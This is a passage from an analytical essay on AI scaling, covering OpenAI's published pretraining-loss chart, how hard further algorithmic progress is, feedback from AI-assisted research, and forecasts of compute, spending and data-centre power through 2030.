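In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a way to check part of this history. Pachocki's essay proposing limits tied to loss included a chart of the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that the test data is a fixed snapshot of company code that the models did not see in training. The GPT-4.5 team had already said in 2025 that OpenAI's own code was its best test because the team knew the code was not on the internet.

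The essay's text gives a few of the values. Others appear only as points on the chart, which Mowshowitz described on thezvi.

| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | OpenAI's text |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | OpenAI's text |
| GPT-4.5 | similar to GPT-5.5 | Mowshowitz's reading of the chart |
| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | Mowshowitz's reading of the chart |
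| GPT-5.6 Sol | in the region of 0.82 | Microsoft's comparison with its own model |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | OpenAI's text |
| Next internal model | lower than GPT-6.2 | Mowshowitz's reading of the chart |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 2.5 tokens, and 0.76 to 2.1. Code is far more predictable than ordinary text, so these losses are much lower than those in the scaling-law example.

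Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. He counts GPT-4.5 as an exception because of its size. He dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3. The loss had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, and the next internal model's loss was lower still.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation by AI, although AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* similarly describes that model as the result of years of research and large bets on pretraining, RL and alignment.

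If the series is accurate, the flat years did not mark the end of pretraining, but they don't fit steady scaling either. Sutskever said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, and nothing in OpenAI's flagship models over the next year contradicted him. The largest fall on the chart came after that, and extending the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would not have predicted it.

But the chart shows only the models OpenAI chose to build, and GPT-4o was designed to be cheap to run. If a company stops training larger base models for its main products, its line will be flat whether or not scaling still works. Even the 2026 fall doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI changed its methods at the same time.

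### What could distort the series

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file of code into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total loss of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/900, or about 1.01 per token. A better model could therefore appear no better. The 10% reduction in tokens is only an illustration, but a change in this direction would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was.

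It would explain the fall in 2026 only if the tokenizer changed again. Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, has said that his company's MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models and is directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggests using bits per byte for comparisons between companies with different tokenizers.

The choice of test data could matter more. OpenAI's customers increasingly use its models for code, and a developer that puts more code into its training data will lower the loss on code faster than the loss on other text. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. A weaker form of the same effect could exaggerate the improvement of the 2026 models. A loss series on general text from the same models would help settle this, but OpenAI has not published one.

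The test may also resemble the training data too closely. If it does, as the GPT-4.5 team explained, a change that only helps a model memorise will seem to make it more intelligent. Using a fixed snapshot keeps the test from getting easier as the code changes, but newer training data can still become more like the test.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts that Ord is right but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits there is little test data. A small sample makes each value less precise, but it is less likely to produce a trend on its own, because every model is tested on the same files, and a file that happens to be easy is easy for all of them.

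Microsoft's result is some evidence that OpenAI's scores didn't improve only because its code had leaked into its own training data. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on the same code and got 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model from another company should not have done so well if such a leak were the only cause. But Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, and its score is not evidence about the further fall to 0.76.

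The size of the improvement depends heavily on the lowest loss that models in the series could reach, which nobody knows. If that floor is 0.5, the removable loss fell from 0.41 with GPT-4 to 0.26, a reduction of 37%. If it is 0.7, the removable loss fell from 0.21 to 0.06, a reduction of 71%.

In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the gap above the floor shrinks by about a third with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would equal about one order of magnitude of effective compute with the lower floor and about three with the higher. This is only a rough guide, because the true rate for code may be quite different. But it shows why two people can agree on every point of the chart and still disagree about how much progress it represents.

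Pachocki adds that progress will seem to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. The apparent slowdown follows from the definition of a floor. The claim about intelligence is a conjecture that would be hard to disprove, since a believer could explain a flattening curve as a sign of rapid progress.

Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's model began to produce important mathematical results when its loss reached about 0.76, but he questions whether the timing alone shows that the lower loss was responsible, because RL, tools and much else were improving over the same months.

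### Capability during the flat years

Finished models have scored higher every year on measures of capability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On this index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose 24 points in 29 months, or about 10 points a year, while the loss of OpenAI's mainstream base models hardly changed. From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year, while the loss fell steeply. But Epoch AI finds that the best scores had already begun rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The steep fall in loss therefore had little or no visible effect on the index.

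One explanation is that better pretraining took over from RL just as the easy gains from RL were running out. Ord's calculation of how quickly further RL becomes expensive makes that plausible. Another is that the index measures the new abilities poorly, because a point on it has no fixed meaning outside the benchmarks, and many of those were nearly solved by 2026. The public figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

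In either case, a developer met an obstacle or a poor return in one stage of training and made progress in another. RL on smaller models improved mathematics more cheaply than GPT-4.5 had. This gives some support to people who expect new problems to keep appearing. It also weakens their favourite evidence a little, since the index can rise without anybody solving the problem in pretraining. OpenAI seems to have mostly worked around that problem for nearly two years.

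### The falling cost of old scales

Once a size of model is no longer at the frontier, training it becomes routine surprisingly fast. To train GPT-2, which it released in 2019, OpenAI used 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 in all. In January 2026 Karpathy reported that nanochat, his own small training program, could reach a slightly higher average score than GPT-2 over 22 tests in about three hours on a single server with eight H100s, for about $73 (both sets of figures quoted in Willison, 2026).

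The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Lower hourly prices explain only a small part of the drop. Karpathy paid about $3 per chip-hour instead of $8, but he needed 24 chip-hours instead of 5,376. Chips had become much faster, and many people had improved the training method, a good number of them through an earlier open project in which people competed to train a small model as quickly as possible.

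At that rate, the cost of repeating a result falls by a factor of ten every two and a half years. If the same rate held for larger models, a run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million five years later. It may not hold, because a GPT-2-sized model fits on one server, so training it avoids nearly all the problems of large clusters. A company repeating a frontier run from five years ago would still have to coordinate thousands of chips, though it would have software that other companies had already debugged.

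The GPT-4.5 team saw the same thing at a much larger scale. Training GPT-4 had been at the limit of what OpenAI could do in 2022, but by 2025 the team thought retraining a model of its class had become much easier. They knew it could be done and how to do it, and they could use the systems they had built for GPT-4.5 for much of the work.

The claim that training is finished is close to true for a model of GPT-2's level, and increasingly true for one of GPT-4's. The nearly identical loss curves of the four K2-Horizon models are another sign of this. Even at these levels, "finished" means only that no obstacles to training remain. Karpathy reached his $73 cost through the latest few improvements to his program, seven years after GPT-2, and people were still finding more.

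## Whether each further step takes more effort and returns less

Engineers could solve every problem in training and still progress more and more slowly, if each solution took more work than the last. So people who expect new problems to keep appearing without end also have to say how fast the effort needed to solve them grows.

### A model of research effort

Economists describe this with an equation that connects the level of a technology, A, with the research effort behind it, R:

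growth of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Growth here means proportional growth per year, in units chosen so that the formula needs no constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort, R, helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the level, A, rises. If β is zero, a team of fixed size can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If β is positive, steady growth requires R^λ to rise in proportion to A^β.

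*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applied this model to computer chips. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law), which gives 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, or an increase of about 3 million times. Research effort, measured as the industry's research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, rose 18-fold over the same period. If λ is 1, then 18 = (3 million)^β, so β is about 0.2.

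With β at 0.2, each doubling of density raised the effort needed to sustain the pace by about 15%, and these increases compounded. If the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, the equation implies that density would have grown only a thousandfold by 2014 and would by then have been doubling every eight years.

The result depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried narrower and broader definitions of the industry's research, under which effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, giving a β of 0.14 to 0.22. These values are low compared with the US economy as a whole, for which β is more than 3.

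Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to describing this rise in research effort as ideas getting harder to find. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 is a far larger absolute gain than the first doubling, so it naturally takes more researchers. That is a reasonable complaint about the word "harder". But an order of magnitude is a ratio, and the effort needed for each doubling did rise.

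### What the chip industry solved, and what stopped

From the 1990s, the chip industry published roadmaps that listed the requirements for future chips year by year. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors marked a requirement red if nobody knew how to manufacture chips that met it. So many requirements a few years ahead were red that engineers spoke of a "red brick wall".

One of the problems was that the insulating layer between a transistor's control electrode and the silicon below had become only a few atoms thick and was leaking current. In 2007 Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator, which could be thicker and still do the same job, and transistor density kept rising.

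Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, stopped rising quickly. Intel's first microprocessor ran at less than one megahertz in 1971, and its fastest reached nearly four gigahertz in 2004. Two decades later, its fastest ran at about six gigahertz.

The obstacle was heat. A transistor's power consumption is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 times its old size. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 times their old values, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power and area both fall by half, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

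By about 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors leaked too much current at low voltages even when switched off. With the same shrinkage and speed-up at a fixed voltage, each transistor uses the same power in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to build more processor cores that work in parallel. GPUs take this design furthest, with thousands of small cores.

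In 2005, a person could correctly say that the old way of making processors faster was finished and still expect decades of further progress in density. Progress in density may eventually end too. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the law has already stalled by some measures and is approaching fundamental physical limits by others.

### Where AI training differs from chips

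Chip density rose through research, but AI models also improve because companies buy more compute. The closest counterpart to chip density is therefore algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast this efficiency grows. They settle on a threefold increase per year and assume that research effort, including staff and compute for experiments, also triples. If effort and efficiency grow equally fast and λ is 1, β is about 1. The table compares this with chips and with other estimates of algorithmic progress, keeping the same growth in effort.

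| Technology | β if λ is 1 | Effort needed to keep pace after a doubling | After a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |
| Training algorithms, if efficiency grows tenfold a year | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Training algorithms, threefold a year | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Training algorithms, 2.5-fold a year | 1.2 | 2.3 times | 16 times |
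| US economy | over 3 | over 8 times | over 1,000 times |

On the middle estimate, the difficulty of improving training algorithms rises much faster than it did for chips. AI companies have made up for this by rapidly increasing their effort. If effort triples each year, it rises 18-fold in 2.6 years, an increase that took the chip industry 43 years.

This makes AI more vulnerable to a pause in hiring and spending. If effort stopped growing and β is 1, efficiency would still roughly double in the first year. After five years it would have risen only 6.5-fold, compared with 243-fold if effort had kept tripling every year. But effort cannot triple annually for long, since ten years of that would multiply it by 59,000.

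These figures are rough. Published staff numbers include people who do no research, and outsiders have almost no data on what companies spend running AI models for research. The tenfold estimate covers improvements at every stage of training, while the 2.5-fold estimate covers only pretraining at the largest scale.

The two technologies also differ in how research depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whom the economists cite, found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements therefore help only when a company has enough compute to use them. In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T, after which further research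 has no effect until the company does a larger training run.

If training is even partly like this, research cannot simply replace larger runs, which fits the view that each new scale brings new engineering problems. A shortage of compute would then slow progress both directly and by making new algorithms less useful.

### How much compute a lower loss takes

Each further step can also return less. Toby Ord, who argued that RL scales poorly, makes a similar case about pretraining in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from Kaplan's 2020 scaling law, in which loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

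Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow with such a high power of the result. Ord argues that better algorithms don't change this, because they only divide the compute needed for any given loss by a constant. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "probably it's game over" after two more halvings.

The figure of a million depends on what counts as error. Kaplan's formula has no minimum loss above zero, so all of the loss counts as removable. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, most of the loss is a minimum that compute cannot lower, and halving the rest takes about 50 times as much compute. That is still a large increase, but a company can plan for it within a few years. A curve that approaches such a minimum has to flatten faster than a power law, even if the removable part keeps shrinking steadily. Ord instead takes this flattening in Chinchilla's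 curve as a sign of even worse scaling.

Ord also finds progress per dollar poor but progress per year impressive. By the estimates he uses, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or a millionfold in five and a half years. He thinks Sutskever and Amodei were right to be excited by the early scaling laws, because a company could afford experiments thousands of times larger than any before. He allows that the practical and financial value of models may grow much faster than their technical scores.

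In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord argues that scaling's contribution to AI progress will fall by half, which would make researchers more important than they have been in recent years. If he is right, the rising cost of research would also matter more, because more of the progress would have to come from research.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere Labs, doubts that model size explains as much about performance as supporters of scaling believe. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker found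 the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

The small Llama 3 has about a twentieth as many parameters as Falcon, but the difference in training compute is smaller. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, so the newer model used around a fifth of the compute. That saving is still large, and it shows how much can be gained from better data and methods.

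Hooker's examples are better evidence that any particular large model loses its value quickly than that size has stopped helping. To show that size has stopped helping, she would need small models that match large ones trained with the same methods. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 did much better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

Transformer offers another explanation for why companies had turned away from larger pretraining runs by the time of GPT-5. They needed time to build bigger data centres, and meanwhile they had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. Both reasons are temporary. OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, which the company attributes partly to investment in compute. That fits this account better than the claim that scaling has stopped working.

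According to Dubach, Hooker's more lasting objection is that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not what a model with a lower loss will be able to do.

### What a small fall in loss can bring

People who expect scaling to keep improving models answer that small drops in loss have repeatedly brought large new abilities. Pachocki lists examples in OpenAI's essay on loss limits. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, whose loss was only about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, could make productive use of written reasoning, which later led to the reasoning models.

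These gains did not always show up in benchmarks at first. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that critics scoffed at GPT-3 when it came out in 2020. They thought it absurd to train a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better scores.

A small drop in average loss can come from a large improvement on a few difficult tokens. Suppose a model already predicts 99% of tokens as well as it ever will, and the remaining 1% are the difficult steps in an argument or a program. If the probability it gives to the right token at those steps rises from 5% to 50%, its loss on them falls by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by only 0.023, as much as it did in the last tenfold step of the scaling-law example.

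The same 0.023 fall in loss could also come from slightly better guesses about spelling and punctuation, and the two cases can't be told apart from the loss alone. This limits what can be concluded from Pachocki's list. The record is good reason to doubt that shrinking gains in loss mean shrinking gains in ability, but it can't be used to calculate one from the other, and the next equally small fall could bring a smaller improvement in ability.

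### How much research AI already does

If each step requires more effort than people can supply, AI might supply the rest. AI companies have published several measures of its contribution. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its programming tool Claude Code. Code output per person rose eightfold.

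Writing eight times as much code does not make research eight times as fast. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the researcher works only 1.8 times as fast overall. Some of the increase may also come from writing longer code for the same task. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers estimated that they worked about four times as fast with AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower.

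Anthropic has also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. This measure is more relevant to training than lines of code, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report in which the daily cost of the median researcher's AI use rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and around $600 by late August. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that researchers had gained access to GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers found the models worth using, or at least that the company let them spend the money, but it doesn't show how much sooner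 they finished their work.

### How strong the feedback is

Better models speed up the research that produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate progress without any growth in staff or compute. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 15 points.

If β is 1, then after a tenfold gain in efficiency it takes ten times as much research effort to keep improving at the same pace. The loop sustains itself only if the 15 extra points of capability raise research effort tenfold. Each point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to raise research effort by about 15%, compounded continuously.

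The economists estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's fourfold speed-up, although they doubt that number. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

Even so, feedback of this strength would matter. If a company increases its research effort by 10%, efficiency eventually rises by 10% too, and the better models add about another 6% to effort. Further additions of 3.6%, 2.2% and so on bring the total increase close to 25%. Above the threshold, each addition would be larger than the one before.

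The conclusion is sensitive to the numbers behind it. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year because of AI use, the threshold rises. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the tools improved quickly. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points added 19%.

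In a METR note (2026), two of the people who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is most useful for identifying what companies would need to disclose, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models.

### What could hold AI research back

Experiments take compute as well as ideas. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other work. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but there is only enough compute to test as many as before, most will have to wait. Better judgement about which ideas to test would help, but only to a limited extent.

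AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of a run's compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The run still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so the overall gain is less than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of rapid progress that fades once the improved part accounts for little of the remaining compute. Some parts can also improve only so far. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency on that chip.

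For large training runs, the most worrying gap in AI's abilities is debugging. According to the system cards that the economists reviewed, recent models usually outperformed people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. The PyTorch bug that OpenAI's engineers took so long to find was a complex debugging problem. AI may therefore help least with the failures that appear when a run grows. GPT-6 Astra and its successors have since overtaken the models in those system cards, so the gap may already be smaller.

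Other economists expect the feedback to overcome such obstacles. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, but Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether that will happen.

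Pachocki forecasts that pretraining advances may surge as soon as 2027, based on AI's recent progress in mathematics. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. The history of training supports this point. Developers followed Kaplan's advice on model size for two years before Hoffmann's team corrected it, and the tiny constant in the Adam optimizer weakened the updates of large models until someone investigated.

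If researchers have missed many insights, progress could surge even if β is high, because AI could find many of them at once. The surge might not last, since AI would find the easiest ones first. New pretraining ideas also take longer to confirm than a formal proof, which a computer can check quickly. They need test runs, which occupy a cluster for just as long whether a person or an AI had the idea.

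## Forecasts of when progress in training will slow

Any forecast of AI progress includes an assumption about problems nobody has encountered yet. Forecasters can assume that engineers will solve them as fast as before, consider only known limits, or estimate how much compute, money and labour the solutions will take. Depending on which approach they choose, they predict that progress will slow from 2027, slow around 2030, or speed up before it slows.

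### How forecasters treat unsolved problems

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a past trend. Past growth already includes the delays that past problems caused, so anyone who extends it assumes that future problems will take about as long to solve. The forecaster doesn't need to know what those problems are. The method fails when the trend comes from an unusual period. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have expected a 36-fold increase, but the actual increase was about sixfold.

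One explanation is that the surge used up a reserve of chip-making capacity and text that the industry could use only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch quickly to AI chips. Large amounts of digital text had also not yet been used for training.

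Other forecasters list what a larger run needs, estimate how much of each input will be available, and take the scarcest as the ceiling. They tend to assume that current methods won't change. Villalobos and colleagues, for example, forecast a text shortage by 2024, but better filtering and repeated use of the same text overturned that forecast. Forecasters also leave out limits they didn't think of. Epoch AI's 2024 list covered electricity, chips, data and delays inside the cluster, but not the security failures that led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop training runs in 2026.

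The third method models inputs and effort, with equations like the one for research effort and chip density. Forecasters can use it to calculate the effect of slower growth in compute or staff, but small errors in the assumed rates compound over several years. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that the real world has moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, the group's detailed scenario. Until recently, the group's model left out the time it takes to train a new model with better algorithms, so improvements took effect too early. An older version of the model gave December 2028 as the median date for an AI that outperforms human programmers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, distrusted that version and guessed 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

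### What a delay does to the growth rate

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 1/log₁₀(g) years to grow by an order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate an order of magnitude takes 1.4 years. At twofold growth, it takes 3.3 years.

If engineers now need half a year longer than before to get a job working properly at each new size, a tenfold increase that took 1.43 years will take 1.93. Growth then falls to 10^(1/1.93), or about 3.3-fold a year.

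| Yearly growth without the delay | Years per order of magnitude | Years with half a year added | Yearly growth with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.3-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.1-fold |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.8-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 6.8 | 7.3 | 1.4-fold |

The same delay matters much more when clusters grow quickly. At 1.4-fold growth a year, it hardly changes the rate, because engineers have nearly seven years to prepare for each tenfold step. Work done before the cluster is ready adds no delay. OpenAI's team prepared for GPT-4.5 for about a year while waiting for its new machines, so only problems still unsolved when the run began could delay the run.

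If every order of magnitude brings the same delay, compute grows more slowly but at a steady rate. If the problems also get harder, growth keeps slowing. Suppose the delay is half a year at the first step and doubles each time, to one, two and four years. Four orders of magnitude then take about 13 years, compared with just under six without delays. Compute never stops growing, but after the third step it grows so slowly that an outsider could easily think it had stopped.

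Shortages of money, power and chips can limit training even when the software runs well. Better debugging doesn't add generating capacity or give a company the budget for a larger cluster.

### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time. The Decoder described such a run as roughly 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles. Epoch AI also considered a limit it called the "latency wall", the minimum time per update, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated as well.

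Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a later report, *AI in 2030*, which forecasts that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will keep growing exponentially to 2030. The report lists loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons growth might slow. It also allows for faster growth if AI takes over much of the research.

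The training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP projected in 2024 is still possible. When Epoch AI compiled its main findings, the largest run it knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The projected run is 400 times as large. Training compute would grow that much in 3.7 years if it increased fivefold a year, or in 4.3 years if it increased fourfold. Either rate, counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025, would put the run in 2029. The projection now depends mainly on whether companies will pay for the run and whether suppliers can deliver.

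### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At fourfold growth, Anthropic's current rate of nearly $40 billion a year would reach about $640 billion by late 2028.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, forecasts that buyers worldwide will spend a total of $758 billion on AI chips in 2028. Anthropic's compute bill covers more than chips, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they make two more years of fourfold growth hard to believe.

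EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that in November 2026 SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast by 28% for 2028 and by 40% for 2030. It did so mainly because the leading AI companies had added recurring revenue more slowly in the third quarter, and because lenders and investors were offering less money for infrastructure. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centres were a smaller reason.

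In the new forecast, spending grows by only about 10% a year between 2028 and 2030. If each dollar buys 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computing every year, as it has recently, the capacity of the chips sold would grow about 1.6-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly five years. This may understate the growth in compute, because *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes most of the reduction in the forecast to lower prices rather than fewer chips. Cheaper chips reduce Nvidia's revenue, but they let a developer on a fixed budget train a larger model.

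Some forecasters expect an earlier peak. UDN's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈* reports that Goldman Sachs thinks capital spending on AI could peak as early as the first half of 2027. Sam Altman has warned that several chipmakers are planning around the same few customers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. If each chipmaker counts on the same order, some of the chips they plan to make won't sell. Altman has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI buys chips and benefits from lower prices.

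### Power and building sites

A data centre with about 1.1 gigawatts of power costs around $35 billion, judging by Epoch AI's figures for the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. In a white paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. At the New Carlisle price, a cluster for such a run would cost $130 billion to $510 billion.

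The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. From 1.1 gigawatts in spring 2026, that trend would reach 4 gigawatts in late 2027 and 16 in mid-2029, so the range for 2030 doesn't require faster growth. The world's total supply of power for data centres also looks sufficient for one very large run. In *Datacenters 2027*, an October report from SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect builders to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027. They count over 24 gigawatts at 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed that builders would add only about 25 gigawatts in total.

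Nvidia's chief executive said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030, according to Fakti.bg. Epoch AI found that AI power use is divided about equally among training, experiments and running finished models. If OpenAI divides its power the same way, it will have about 4 gigawatts for training in 2030, at the bottom of the expected range. It could train a larger model by taking power from its experiments or customers, but interrupting either for months would be expensive.

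Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster than its power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI counts it in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs that would match the site's chips, and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The plans that Epoch AI had listed by June 2026 show how uneven this growth can be:

| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents |
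|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| July 2026 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (planned) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

No site sets a new record for 15 months after July 2026. By September 2027 the largest site is about a year behind the trend, but four months later it has almost caught up. Someone who looked only at the gap could announce the end of scaling shortly before the largest jump in the series. But if three sites were delayed by a few months, the slowdown would be real.

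If a developer used all of Hyperion for one 90-day job, at the speed Meta's GPUs reached when training Llama 3, the run would use about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is more than 20 times Grok 4's training compute but about a seventeenth of the run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. If the largest sites keep growing at their recent rate, one could support a run of that size by mid-2030. Developers could get there sooner by using 8-bit numbers, training for longer or combining several sites.

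### Chips and lead times

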